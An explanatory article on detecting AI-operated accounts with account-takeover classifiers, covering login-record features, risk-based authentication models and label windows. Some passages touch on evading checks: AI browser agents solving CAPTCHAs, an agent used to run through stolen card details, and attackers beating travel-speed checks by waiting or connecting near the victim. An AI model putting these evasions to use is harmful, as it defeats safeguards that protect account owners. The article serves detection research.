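# Detecting AI-operated accounts with account-takeover classifiers trained on login records and moderation flags

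## Account takeover, AI-operated accounts and login records

Account takeover is the use of an online account by someone who gained control of it without the owner's permission. Criminals take over email, shopping, bank and social media accounts to send spam, deceive the owner's contacts or steal money, and large online services run software that looks for signs of takeover. One common tool is a classifier, a program that learns from past accounts to sort new ones into suspicious and ordinary. It can use login telemetry, the server's record of each sign-in or session renewal. Its examples of suspicious accounts usually come from flags, the marks that accounts receive from moderators, user reports and automatic rules.

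AI agents now operate some of the same accounts. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, for instance on websites. An account is AI-operated if an AI agent chooses and carries out its actions in some or all sessions. Often the owner has asked for this. There may then be no victim and no moment of takeover, and it is not clear that a classifier built to catch thieves, or a new one built the same way, would find the account.

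### The life cycle of a compromised account

*Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues, 2018) describes the stages that an account, such as an email account its owner has used for years, goes through when an attacker takes it over. The study used four months of 2016 data from a very large, unnamed service, and its outline of these stages still holds.

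An account can be compromised through phishing or credential stuffing. In phishing, the owner follows a link in a message to a copy of the service's sign-in page and types the password into it. In credential stuffing, criminals try passwords stolen from one site in bulk on others, which works when owners reuse passwords. The account counts as compromised once the attacker has the password, even if nothing visible happens for a while. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *Towards Robust Account Takeover Detection in Online Marketplaces*, point out that activity in a compromised account may look normal for long periods, or may mix the attacker's actions with the owner's.

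Eventually the attacker uses the account, typically for spam, phishing or spreading malware. When the service notices, which takes some time, it flags the account and begins to challenge whoever is using it. A simple challenge is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. CAPTCHAs have become somewhat less effective. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of seven AI browsing agents, notes that such agents can use their language model to solve them. Harder challenges follow, such as secret questions or a code sent to the owner's phone, which should stop the attacker but let the owner back in. If they work, the owner regains control and account use gradually returns to normal. If the misuse continues, the service can limit outgoing messages, withdraw some functions or suspend the account. The cycle can repeat. In preliminary experiments,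 Halawa and colleagues found that accounts with an earlier flag were more likely to receive another, possibly because their owners are easier to deceive.

A fake account, which an attacker opened, can be flagged, challenged and suspended just as a compromised account can. But it has no rightful owner to return it to and no initial period of honest use. Its maker may give it a realistic profile, imitate ordinary habits and register it from a network address that no other fake account shares. Even so, compromised accounts are harder to detect, because the attacker's activity is surrounded by the owner's legitimate activity.

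### How an AI agent uses an account

An agent that works on websites runs in a loop. Given an instruction, it observes the current state of the page, reasons about the next step, selects an action, executes it, and uses the result in the next round (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Agent Are You?*). If the instruction is to find last month's electricity bill, the agent might click "My account" in one round and "Bills" in the next. At each step, the language model produces a call to a tool, as Wang and colleagues explain, and the surrounding software carries out that call through a browser automation program or Chrome's control interface for developers.

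Some agents read a page from screenshots, while others parse its underlying code or its accessibility tree, an outline of buttons, links and text boxes that screen readers also use. This choice affects what an agent does next. Kang and colleagues note that an agent that relies on screenshots may have to scroll before it can pick a button further down the page, while one that reads the code may already have that button in its input.

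Where the browser runs and how it gets past the sign-in page matter more for login records. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that reads, clicks and types in the owner's browser, on sites where the owner has already signed in. The agent relies on a saved session. When the owner signs in, the site stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that lets the site recognise that browser later. The agent's requests carry this cookie just as the owner's do, so no new sign-in is needed. OpenAI offers a similar extension for its Codex agent.

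An agent can instead use a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies, uses none of the owner's saved passwords or existing sign-ins, and can keep working after the owner closes their laptop. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it pauses while the owner enters the username, password and any second-factor code in a secure form. The form passes them directly to the remote browser, and the model does not see the username or password. The sign-in therefore uses correct credentials supplied by a human, but comes from a browser that is not on the human's machine. The session persists for later tasks until it expires.

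Software can also supply the credentials. 1Password (2026), which makes a password manager, announced a system in which the agent asks for a login, the owner approves on their own device, and the password manager fills in the form without showing the agent the password. The company describes giving the agent the password directly as a common shortcut, but it sells a competing product.

### Four cases

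AI agents can use accounts in quite different situations, and a criminal can use an account without involving an AI agent. Most of what follows concerns four cases.

| Case | Who chooses the actions | Owner's permission | Moment of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated agent | An AI agent, for the owner | Yes | None |
| Hijacked account run by an agent | An AI agent, for a criminal | No | Yes |
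| Account created for an agent to run | An AI agent, for whoever opened the account | No separate owner to ask | None |
| Account run by a human fraudster | A person | No, if hijacked; no separate owner if fake | Yes, if hijacked; none if fake |

A takeover classifier should find hijacked accounts, whether a person or an AI operates them, while a classifier for AI-operated accounts should find the cases in the first three rows. Only the cases in the second row should be found by both.

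The delegated agent is the best documented case. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, found that large US banks are detecting outside AI agents in customer accounts, and that these agents generally have the customer's permission and login details. The banks still call this access unauthorised because most of them require humans to log in to their own accounts. The owner's permission therefore does not imply the service's, and a service may have good reason to look for delegated agents even when nobody has stolen anything.

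There is less evidence of agents running hijacked accounts. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, has seen criminals use an AI browser agent to run through stolen card details, a related crime but not account takeover. One bank executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell whether a user has authorised an agent or the agent has gained access some other way. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Neither remark shows how often agents run hijacked accounts.

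An account created for an agent may be harmless, such as a mailbox that a company gives its software assistant, or it may be one of hundreds that a spammer runs. Either way, it may have no earlier period of human use for comparison. The list includes human fraudsters for contrast, because a classifier trained on older flags will have learned mostly from their accounts.

Control of an account can also alternate between its owner and an agent, sometimes within a single session. The owner of the Leeds account might read mail at breakfast, then let an agent sort the inbox and step in when it gets stuck. OpenAI lets the owner take control of the cloud browser from a phone or computer. An account is therefore rarely AI-operated entirely, and a label on the whole account will cover many sessions in which a person did everything.

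### How widely agents act in accounts

Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security figures cited by Fortune (2026). Most agent activity takes place outside accounts. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that 77% of agent activity in 2025 was on product and search pages, compared with 8.8% on account pages and 5% on authentication pages. For August 2026, when total agent traffic rose by 27%, HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports 7.1% on account pages and 5.5% on authentication pages. If the two reports use the same page categories, the share of agent activity inside accounts has not grown since 2025, but the amount has, because total agent traffic is much larger.

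HUMAN Security found that between July and August the share of agent traffic going to account pages rose, while the share going to authentication fell from 7%. It suggested that people prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent take over. That fits the products described above, but persistent sessions would produce the same figures, since an agent that stays signed in needs the sign-in page less often. The data also come from the company's own customers, among whom financial services received only 0.4% of agent traffic, so they are weak evidence about the banks that worried Mills's sources.

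### What a login record contains

Here is an invented record for the Leeds account, with fields modelled on those that Halawa and colleagues had.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 7f3a91 | A code that stands for the account |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 07:42:18 | When the server handled the event |
| Action | Login | Other values include logout and device authentication |
| Source | Web | As opposed to, say, the mobile app |
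| Method | Password | Another value is a switch from a second account |
| Result | Success | Other values include invalid password and session extension |
| Network | 203.0.113.27, AS64500 | The internet address, and the number of the larger network it belongs to, such as a broadband provider's |
| Location | Leeds, United Kingdom | An estimate, here from the internet address |
| Location status | Neutral | Whether the service already trusts this location |
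| Browser or app | Chrome on Windows | The browser's own description of itself |

A session renewal, in which the site extends a sign-in without asking for the password again, leaves a record of the same form. An engineer computes summary figures for each account from many such records, such as the number of different locations in a week.

The record does not include in-page behaviour (typing, scrolling, clicking and pointer movement), which only a script on the page can collect. It also leaves out the messages the user sent, the goods the user bought and the reasons for either. It does not show who signed in, because every field except the time could be the same whether the owner typed the password or a password manager filled it in for an agent working in the owner's browser.

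Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Jurišić and Tomičić, who are designing an artificial dataset for research on takeovers, sort marketplace events into authentication, messaging, browsing and transactions. Login records cover only authentication. They think a fraudulent login becomes a detectable threat only in combination with other changes, such as a change in the timing of messages. They present this as a design principle and report no experiment. Halawa and colleagues, by contrast, used login data alone.

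### Labels and measures

A supervised classifier learns from labeled examples. Here, the label records whether an account belongs to the target class, such as hijacked accounts. After training, the classifier scores each new account. The service chooses a threshold and raises an alarm for every account that scores above it. A higher threshold generally results in fewer false alarms but more missed targets.

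Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 200 are hijacked, and the classifier raises 500 alarms.

| | Hijacked | Not hijacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| No alarm | 100 | 99,400 | 99,500 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

- Base rate, the share of all accounts that belong to the target class: 200 / 100,000 = 0.2%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are right: 100 / 500 = 20%.
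- Recall, the share of targets that the classifier finds: 100 / 200 = 50%.
- False positive rate, the share of non-targets that set off an alarm: 400 / 99,800 = 0.4%.

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all accounts it sorts correctly, is 99.5%. This is a poor guide to its performance, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.8%.

The same false positive rate can go with very different precision, depending on how rare the target is:

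precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 20 of the 100,000 accounts were hijacked, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would raise about 411 alarms, of which 10 would be correct, and precision would fall from 20% to 2.4%. The base rate for AI-operated accounts is hard to estimate. HUMAN Security's percentages are shares of agent traffic, and one busy agent in one account can produce a lot of traffic.

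The table also requires knowing which accounts are hijacked, but in practice the service knows only which accounts have a flag. Halawa and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the service later flagged the account. If a hijacked account escaped notice, they would have classed it as "not hijacked" and counted an alarm for it as a mistake.

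## Turning login records into features

Features are the summary figures that a classifier uses for each account, and together they form the account's row of data. Halawa and colleagues had hundreds of billions of login events to process, so they chose features that need little computation, mostly counting.

### From events to one row per account

Halawa and colleagues used 13 features. Three are the total numbers of login attempts, successful logins and failed logins. Nine count distinct values, such as different locations or browsers. The last is whether the owner has verified a mobile number, which does not depend on any login.

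Here is an invented week for the Leeds account, from 9 to 15 November 2026. All six events have the action "login" and a neutral location status.

| Time | Source | Method | Result | Network | Location | Browser or app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 07:40 | Web | Password | Success | AS64500 | Leeds | Chrome on Windows |
| Tue 07:51 | Web | Password | Invalid password | AS64500 | Leeds | Chrome on Windows |
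| Tue 07:52 | Web | Password | Success | AS64500 | Leeds | Chrome on Windows |
| Thu 07:42 | Web | Password | Success | AS64500 | Leeds | Chrome on Windows |
| Thu 07:54 | Mobile app | Saved session | Session extension | AS64501 | London | Mail app on Android |
| Sat 09:05 | Web | Password | Success | AS64502 | Edinburgh | Chrome on Windows |

The owner was in Leeds all Thursday. The phone renewed its session over a mobile network that connects to the internet in London, so the service's IP address database placed the phone there. On Saturday the owner used the laptop in an Edinburgh hotel.

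Halawa and colleagues computed the features for each day and then combined the daily values over the data window, the period an account's features cover (usually one week in their study). In this example, a session renewal counts as an attempt but not as a successful login.

| Feature | Mon | Tue | Thu | Sat | Sum of days | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login attempts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
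| Successful logins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Failed logins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different sources | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Different methods | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Different results | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Different results of password logins | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Different actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Different locations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Different location statuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
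| Different networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Different browsers or apps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Verified mobile number | | | | | Yes | Yes |

The account's row could use either of the last two columns. Halawa and colleagues do not say how they combine days. A sum mixes up how much an account moves with how often its owner signs in. An owner who signs in from the same place every day has a sum of seven locations but a weekly count of one. The weekly count avoids this problem, but the engineer has to keep the names of the places to compute it, because daily counts of 1, 1, 2 and 1 could come from between two and five different places.

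The row leaves out the order and timing of the events, and which places they came from. An account with events from Leeds, Lagos and Lima would have the same location count as this one, three.

### What the importances mean

Halawa and colleagues gave the rows to a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose results the program combines. Each tree sorts accounts through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an account had more than two locations. A feature's importance is its share of all the separation between flagged and unflagged accounts that the trees achieve. The four highest were:

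- different locations: 20.07%
- successful logins: 15.94%
- different networks: 15.14%
- failed logins: 8.70%

The other nine features share the remaining 40%.

A feature's importance percentage doesn't show whether the forest relies on high values, low values, or both. The forest might use successful logins to pick out very busy accounts, nearly idle ones, or both in different branches.

The percentages do not show cause either, and Halawa and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why a feature works. Locations and networks are both derived from the internet address and tend to rise together, so how importance is divided between them is partly arbitrary. A high count may also reflect something else, such as heavy use of the account. Some flags came from rules about networks, such as flagging an account that signed in from a blacklisted one. Part of the importance of networks may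 therefore reflect how the service assigns flags rather than how people lose their passwords. This kind of measure also tends to favour features with many possible values over a yes-or-no feature like the verified number.

### Counting and comparing

Counts measure how variable an account is. They suited Halawa and colleagues, who wanted to predict which owners would become victims and so studied habits from before the takeover. Counts are less useful for detecting a takeover when the intruder logs in. If a retired teacher who always signs in from home has one login from abroad, the number of locations rises only from one to two, which is still fewer than the five a sales representative may have every week.

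The alternative is to compare each login with the account's own history. In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) tried the simplest version on LinkedIn data, checking whether each login came from a country where the member had signed in before.

| Type of login | Country appears in the member's history |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 96.3% |
| Compromised account | 93.3% |
| Botnet attack | 1.0% |

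Challenging every login from a new country would have stopped 99% of the attempts by this botnet (a group of infected computers that a criminal controls), but it would also have challenged 3.7% of legitimate logins. It would have caught only 6.7% of the compromised accounts. LinkedIn's defences already checked the country, so most of the thieves who got in had logged in from a country that matched the account's.

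### The likelihood-ratio model

Freeman and colleagues then built a finer comparison. Their model scores each login that has a correct password, and the service challenges the user if the score is high. Security researchers call this risk-based authentication. The score is:

score = [p(u | A) / p(u | L)] × ∏ₖ [p(A | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L)]

Here u is the account, A means an attack, L means a legitimate login, and xₖ is the value of feature k, such as a particular internet address. ∏ₖ multiplies the terms for all the features together.

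- p(xₖ | u, L) is how often the value appears in the owner's legitimate logins.
- p(xₖ) is how often it appears in everyone's logins.
- p(A | xₖ) is the value's reputation, the chance that a login with it is an attack. A service can estimate this from past abuse or buy an estimate.
- p(u | A) is the chance that an attack targets this account. Without better information, the service can assume that all accounts are equally likely targets.
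- p(u | L) is the account's share of all legitimate logins.

The formula starts from the ratio p(x, u | A) / p(x, u | L), which compares how likely an attacker and the owner are to produce this login. If a service knew both probabilities exactly, no other test would catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. But it has seen too few attacks to estimate the numerator directly, so Freeman and colleagues assume that the features are independent, which lets their probabilities be multiplied. They also assume that attackers do not tailor their address or browser to the victim, so p(xₖ | u, A) equals p(xₖ | A). Bayes' rule then rewrites p(xₖ | A) as p(A | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(A). Since p(A) is the same for every login, the service can leave it out and adjust the threshold instead.

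Suppose Chrome on Windows makes up 30% of everyone's logins and 95% of the Leeds owner's. Then p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L) is 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.32. If Safari on a Mac makes up 10% of everyone's logins but only 0.5% of this owner's, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.005, or 20. Other things being equal, a login from Safari scores about 63 times higher than one from Chrome. A browser that is rare for the owner but common elsewhere raises the score most, because an arbitrary attacker may well use it.

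A service can calculate this score without a list of known takeovers. If it has one, it can raise each term to a power that reflects how useful the term is, and choose those powers with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights.

#### Values the owner has never used

If the owner has never used an address, p(xₖ | u, L) is zero and the division fails. Freeman and colleagues solve this with smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen values. If the history has N logins and the engineer allows for M unseen addresses, an address that appeared c times gets a probability of c / (N + M), and each unseen address gets 1 / (N + M). For example, if N = 9, M = 3, and each login came from a different address, every address gets a probability of 1/12.

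A new address from the owner's usual broadband provider is less strange than one from a new country, so the model also makes estimates within each provider and country. In the paper's example, one provider accounts for three of nine logins. Counting one unseen address in addition to those three logins, the model assigns a new address from that provider a probability of 1/4 × 3/9, or 1/12, compared with 1/18 for a new address from a new country. The model can use the most specific level that has data, or a weighted average of all the levels.

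With these settings, an address the owner has used before gets a probability of 1/9, only twice that of an address in an entirely new country. Freeman and colleagues thought the real difference in risk was much larger. They allowed for many more unseen addresses, which made each one less probable. At a 10% false positive rate, this raised the share of attacks caught from 43% to 88%. The weighted average brought it to 89%.

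#### Results

The LinkedIn test used six months of login history and only two features, the IP address and the browser's user-agent string. The test data came from the following six months and included the botnet attack, accounts that LinkedIn's security team had found to be compromised, and a sample of legitimate logins.

| Features | Attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Address | 44% |
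| Browser | 47% |
| Both, equal weights | 75% |
| Both, fitted weights | 89% |

The best model's AUC was 0.955. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate login, so guessing gives 0.5. When set to challenge one legitimate login in ten, the model caught 95% of the botnet logins and 77% of the compromised accounts. At that setting, if one login in 10,000 were an attack, only about one challenge in 1,100 would go to an attacker.

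Reputation scores were particularly important against attackers who imitated their victims. Freeman and colleagues simulated an attacker who used the victim's exact browser description and an IP address in the same country. The model caught 74% of these logins with reputation scores but only 19% without them.

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested the model on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. They found it more suitable than several general-purpose outlier detectors, partly because the average user had only about four past logins to learn from. Telenor's incident response team had confirmed 87 takeovers, and the model caught 68 of them (78%) at a setting where a typical user with 12 past logins had to give further proof about once every six logins. With so few cases, the 95% confidence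 interval is about 68% to 86%. Unlike Freeman and colleagues, they advise using attack data with caution or not at all, but their reputation estimates came only from failed logins.

A more elaborate comparison can perform worse than simple baselines. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from work at the bank Wells Fargo that compares a login with the past behaviour of the user, of people in similar roles and of the device. On public data from Los Alamos, which includes real logins by a red team (people who attack a system to test it), a reduced version of the framework had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for two simple baselines.

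### Travel-speed checks

A travel-speed check compares two consecutive logins and asks whether one person could have made both. *Trackly* (2026), which describes a platform for monitoring user behaviour, calculates the shortest distance over the Earth's surface with the haversine formula and raises an alarm above 1,000 km/h:

distance = 2r × arcsin √[sin²((φ₂ − φ₁) / 2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²((λ₂ − λ₁) / 2)]

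speed = distance / time between the logins

φ is latitude, λ is longitude and r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The Leeds account would fail this check on Thursday, even though neither the owner nor the phone had left Leeds. Leeds and London are about 272 km apart and the two events were 12 minutes apart, which implies a speed of 1,360 km/h.

Small location errors distort the implied travel speed most when logins are close together in time. If the address database is wrong by 20 km, two logins a minute apart imply 1,200 km/h. An attacker can pass the speed check by waiting. London and New York are about 5,570 km apart, so a login in New York six hours after one in London implies about 930 km/h, a plausible speed for a flight. An attacker can also avoid the wait by connecting through a computer near the victim.

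### Public login datasets

Companies rarely publish login records, because they contain personal information. Wiefling and colleagues deleted their original data for privacy reasons and released an artificial version, the *Login Data Set for Risk-Based Authentication* (2022). It has more than 33 million login attempts by more than 3.3 million users. Most of its fields match those of the Leeds record, but it adds the round-trip time, the delay between the server and the user's device.

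The dataset is suited to testing the Freeman model because it preserves how often categorical values occur, both for each user and overall. It is less suited to other features. The creators partly randomised the login times and derived the cities from artificial addresses, so travel speeds calculated from this data would not reflect real journeys. They also warn against using the dataset in live systems.

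Its takeover label marks logins that the company's incident response team identified as takeovers. This is better evidence than an automatic flag, but the original data had only 87 such logins among 12.5 million successful ones. As with flags, a missed takeover counts as legitimate. Another label marks addresses on a list of known attackers, which is weaker evidence because innocent people may share an address with an attacker. No field records whether an AI agent was using the account.

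Other public datasets are less relevant to the problem. Jurišić and Tomičić found none that covers takeovers in online marketplaces. The widely used CERT data simulate employees who misuse their employer's systems, while BankSim and PaySim simulate payments and have no sessions. A classifier trained on simulated data may also learn quirks of the simulator and then do worse on real users.

### What current systems add

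The record of the Leeds account identifies a type of browser but not a particular device. Many services now try to recognise the device through a browser fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. They can then compute features from the device's history. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposed login system, uses the time a device first accessed the account, the number of successful logins from it and changes in its language settings.

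The security company CrowdStrike applies the idea behind the Freeman model to fingerprints. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, estimate how usual each detail is for a user:

p(detail | user) = (number of the user's events with the detail + α) / (number of the user's events + β)

The small number α reflects how often the user appears with something entirely new, and β is 1. A user who has always used Chrome gets a value near 1 for Chrome and near 0 the first time they use Firefox. The system uses much more than login records, combining these values with information about the address, the customer and actions inside the product. In a live trial, investigators confirmed 13.3% of the system's alerts they reviewed, compared with 3.7% for the older rules. The system targeted misuse of a security product, which can happen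 through account takeover or in other ways.

Features can also describe links between accounts. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues (2025) note that production systems in banking typically score each session on its own. Their paper, *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection*, proposes linking sessions that share an account, device or address. *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that such links make possible. For each device, they count the sessions in the past 7, 30 and 90 days and the number of different accounts involved. They also record how long ago the device first appeared and what share of its earlier sessions turned out to be fraud.

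One study tested different kinds of information on more than 130 million high-risk sessions at a large US bank. The bank's existing model had an AUC of 0.803. A model that used sequences of sessions reached 0.820, as did one that used links between sessions, and adding known fraud in linked sessions raised this to 0.840. However, the sequence model did slightly worse than the existing model on one of the bank's two digital channels. The session data also included more than login telemetry, so the gains may not carry over to a service that has only login records.

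### Human habits that look like attacks

Every family of features will raise false alarms about some ordinary habits.

| Features | Habit | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of locations and networks | Travelling for work, or switching between home broadband and a phone | A second person using the account from elsewhere |
| Counts of browsers and apps | Trying a new browser or replacing a phone | An attacker's device |
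| Failed logins | Forgetting a password, or leaving the old one saved on a tablet | Password guessing |
| Comparison with the account's history | Going on holiday, or signing in for the first time in months | A thief's first login |
| Travel speed | Turning on a VPN, which sends traffic through a server elsewhere | Two people in distant places |
| Device history | Borrowing a laptop or using a hotel computer | A stolen password on an unknown device |
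| Links between accounts | Sharing a family tablet, a library computer or an office network | One criminal working through many accounts |
| Session sequences | Buying a phone and then paying a house deposit | A thief adding a device and emptying the account |

Comparing a login with the account's earlier logins works less well for infrequent users. Their browser may have updated and their IP address may have changed since their last visit, so a legitimate login looks unfamiliar. When Wiefling and colleagues set the model to block 99% of simulated attackers who imitated the victim's country or device, typical daily users had to give further proof of identity at every fourth login, while people who signed in once a week or less had to do so almost every time.

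Drew and colleagues found that a rare but harmless company VPN could raise a user's anomaly score, so they had investigators rank warning signs by seriousness. A suspicious VPN would then count for more than one that was only unusual. A VPN can also hide an attack. If the Leeds owner always used the same VPN server, the account would show one location and one network wherever the owner went, and a thief who connected through that server would match both.

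## Data, buffer and label windows

The features of the Leeds account describe one week, and its label would come from a flag on some later date. To forecast takeovers, Halawa and colleagues needed features from before each one, but they knew only the dates of the flags, so they divided the calendar into windows.

### Definitions and timeline

- The data window is the period from which the engineer computes an account's features.
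- The buffer window is a gap after the data window. If an account receives a flag during the data window or the buffer, the engineer drops it from training.
- The label window is the later period in which a first flag makes an account a positive example.
- The prediction horizon is the number of days after the test data window in which a flag still counts as a correct prediction.

With one-week windows and a 30-day horizon, the timeline looks like this:

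| Days 1–7 | Days 8–14 | Days 15–21 | Days 22–28 | Days 29–58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data window | Training buffer | Training label window | Test data window | Prediction horizon |
| Features | Flags, to drop accounts | Flags, as positive labels | Features | Flags, to check alarms |

More generally, let the training windows last w, b and l days, and let f be the day of an account's first flag. In training, the account is:

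- dropped if f ≤ w + b
- positive if w + b < f ≤ w + b + l
- negative if f > w + b + l, or if it has no flag

If the test data window closes on day p and the horizon is H days, an alarm is correct when p < f ≤ p + H.

Halawa and colleagues used one-week training windows in three experiments and three-week windows in a fourth. The fourth used all 118 days of their data, with 63 for training, 21 for the test data window and 34 for checking the alarms. Long windows also make a classifier out of date before its first use. When the last training window closes, the features are two to three weeks old with one-week windows and six to nine weeks old with three-week windows.

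### Time leakage and attacker contamination

The windows guard against two faults. One is time leakage, where information from after the prediction date gets into the features or the training labels. Suppose an engineer counted failed logins over days 1–21 instead of days 1–7. A flag on day 16 leads to challenges and perhaps a new password, which the owner may mistype several times. The classifier would learn to associate failed logins with flags, but in use it would have to score accounts before any of this had happened.

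Attacker contamination happens when features that should describe the owner include an attacker's logins. If a thief enters an account on day 5 and the service flags it on day 16, the number of locations for days 1–7 may include the thief's. Those logins all came before the prediction date, so checking dates would not reveal the problem. The buffer is meant to remove such accounts.

Contamination by attackers' logins is a problem only for forecasting. A classifier meant to detect a takeover in progress needs those logins among its features. A contaminated forecaster is partly a detector, so its successes are weaker evidence that some owners' habits make them easier to deceive. Halawa and colleagues argue that their system would be useful even if many attacker-controlled accounts had remained in the training data. It might then identify fake accounts that are about to become active, or hijacked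 accounts that the attacker has not yet exploited. A service would want to know about both, but finding them would not support the hypothesis about vulnerable owners.

### A worked example

Here are six invented accounts with a data window of days 1–7. The label window is days 15–21 with a one-week buffer (days 8–14), or days 29–35 with a three-week buffer (days 8–28).

| Account | Takeover | First flag | One-week buffer | Three-week buffer |
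|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 10 | Day 13 | Dropped | Dropped |
| B | Day 5 | Day 16 | Positive, contaminated | Dropped |
| C | Day 17 | Day 19 | Positive, clean | Dropped |
| D | Day 6 | Day 25 | Negative, contaminated | Dropped |
| E | Day 30 | Day 33 | Negative, clean | Positive, clean |
| F | Day 4 | None | Negative, contaminated | Negative, contaminated |

The engineer sees only the flag dates. Account A's features were clean because the thief arrived after the data window, but the engineer can't tell this from the data and drops the account. The one-week buffer fails to remove account B, so the classifier learns that a thief's logins are typical of a future victim. The three-week buffer removes B, but it also removes C, which was a good example. No buffer removes F, because the service never flagged it.

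With a buffer of b days, the engineer drops every account that an attacker took over during the data window and that the service flagged within b days of the takeover, because the flag falls on day w + b at the latest. B's flag came 11 days after the takeover, longer than the one-week buffer. The contaminated positives that remain therefore come from the attackers who went unnoticed the longest, so they are not a random sample of hijacked accounts.

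If flags arrive at a steady rate, a one-week buffer discards about as many flagged accounts as a one-week label window supplies, and a three-week buffer discards three times as many. Halawa and colleagues could accept this loss because they had hundreds of millions of users, but a service with only a few hundred flags a month may be left with too few flagged accounts.

### How long the buffer should be

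The right length depends on the flagging lag, the time from the start of an attacker's control to the first flag. Halawa and colleagues tried to estimate this lag using accounts with at least one login and one flag in a 30-day period. They counted the days between each account's first flag and the last login before it.

| Time from last login to flag | Share of accounts | Share with a longer gap |
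|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 74.31% | 25.69% |
| Up to 2 days | 78.90% | 21.10% |
| Up to 3 days | 81.98% | 18.02% |
| Up to 4 days | 84.89% | 15.11% |
| Up to 5 days | 86.50% | 13.50% |
| Up to 6 days | 88.59% | 11.41% |
| Up to 7 days | 90.00% | 10.00% |
| Up to 21 days | 98.59% | 1.41% |
| Up to 28 days | 100% | None |

Most experiments used a one-week buffer because it covered 90% of these accounts, but the experiment with longer windows used three weeks.

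If the table showed true flagging lags, contamination would be a small problem. An account flagged k days after the data window closes is contaminated if its flagging lag is k days or more. If flags were spread evenly over a one-week label window, at most 29% of the positives would be contaminated without a buffer, 10% with a one-week buffer, and 1.4% with a three-week buffer.

But the lag is counted from the last login before the flag, not from the takeover. If a thief takes over an account on day 5, logs in every day and gets it flagged on day 16, the last login before the flag is on day 15, so the table would record a lag of one day instead of 11. Daily logins by the owner would shorten the recorded lag in the same way. The 74.31% of accounts with a lag of at most one day could therefore include many that were taken over weeks before the flag.

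The 30-day period also excludes many long lags between login and flag. A 21-day lag can appear only if the flag falls on days 22 to 30, because otherwise the login came before the period began. If flags are spread evenly, the measurement misses 70% of such lags. The figure of 100% at 28 days therefore mostly reflects the length of the period. The measurement also excludes accounts that the service never flagged, because they have no lag.

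Both problems make the lag look too short, so one week and three weeks are lower bounds on the buffer the service needed. The measured lag can be too long, however, when a thief steals a session cookie and enters without producing a new login record, because the last login may then predate the takeover.

Studies of payment fraud measure delay from a more useful starting point. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measures the time from the first fraudulent payment on a card to the blocking of the card. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the time fraud reports took to reach the payments company Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026.

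| Source | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawa and colleagues | Last login before the flag | First flag | 74% within a day, 90% within 7 days |
| Nguyen and colleagues | First fraudulent payment | Block on the card | 30% within a day, most within 7 to 10 days |
| Han and colleagues | Payment | Fraud report | 65.5% within 30 days, 93.9% within 90 days, 99% within 135 days |

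These delays do not transfer directly to login accounts, because an automatic system can notice a burst of spam faster than a cardholder notices a strange payment. But they show that a delay measured from the crime can last weeks or months. They may even be too short, because a criminal can hold card details for some time before using them, and Han and colleagues counted only the reports that had arrived by 26 October. For April payments, 99% of the known reports had arrived within 148 days, compared with 124 days for May payments. The cut-off may explain this difference, since May payments had a month less to produce late reports, but faster reporting could also explain it.

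### Other exclusions and what they cost

Halawa and colleagues also removed other accounts from training or testing.

| Accounts removed | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| From training: accounts with a flag before the data window | An attacker may control them again | The classifier does not learn from repeat victims |
| From training: new or dormant accounts | They may be fakes | The classifier has no examples of new customers or occasional users |
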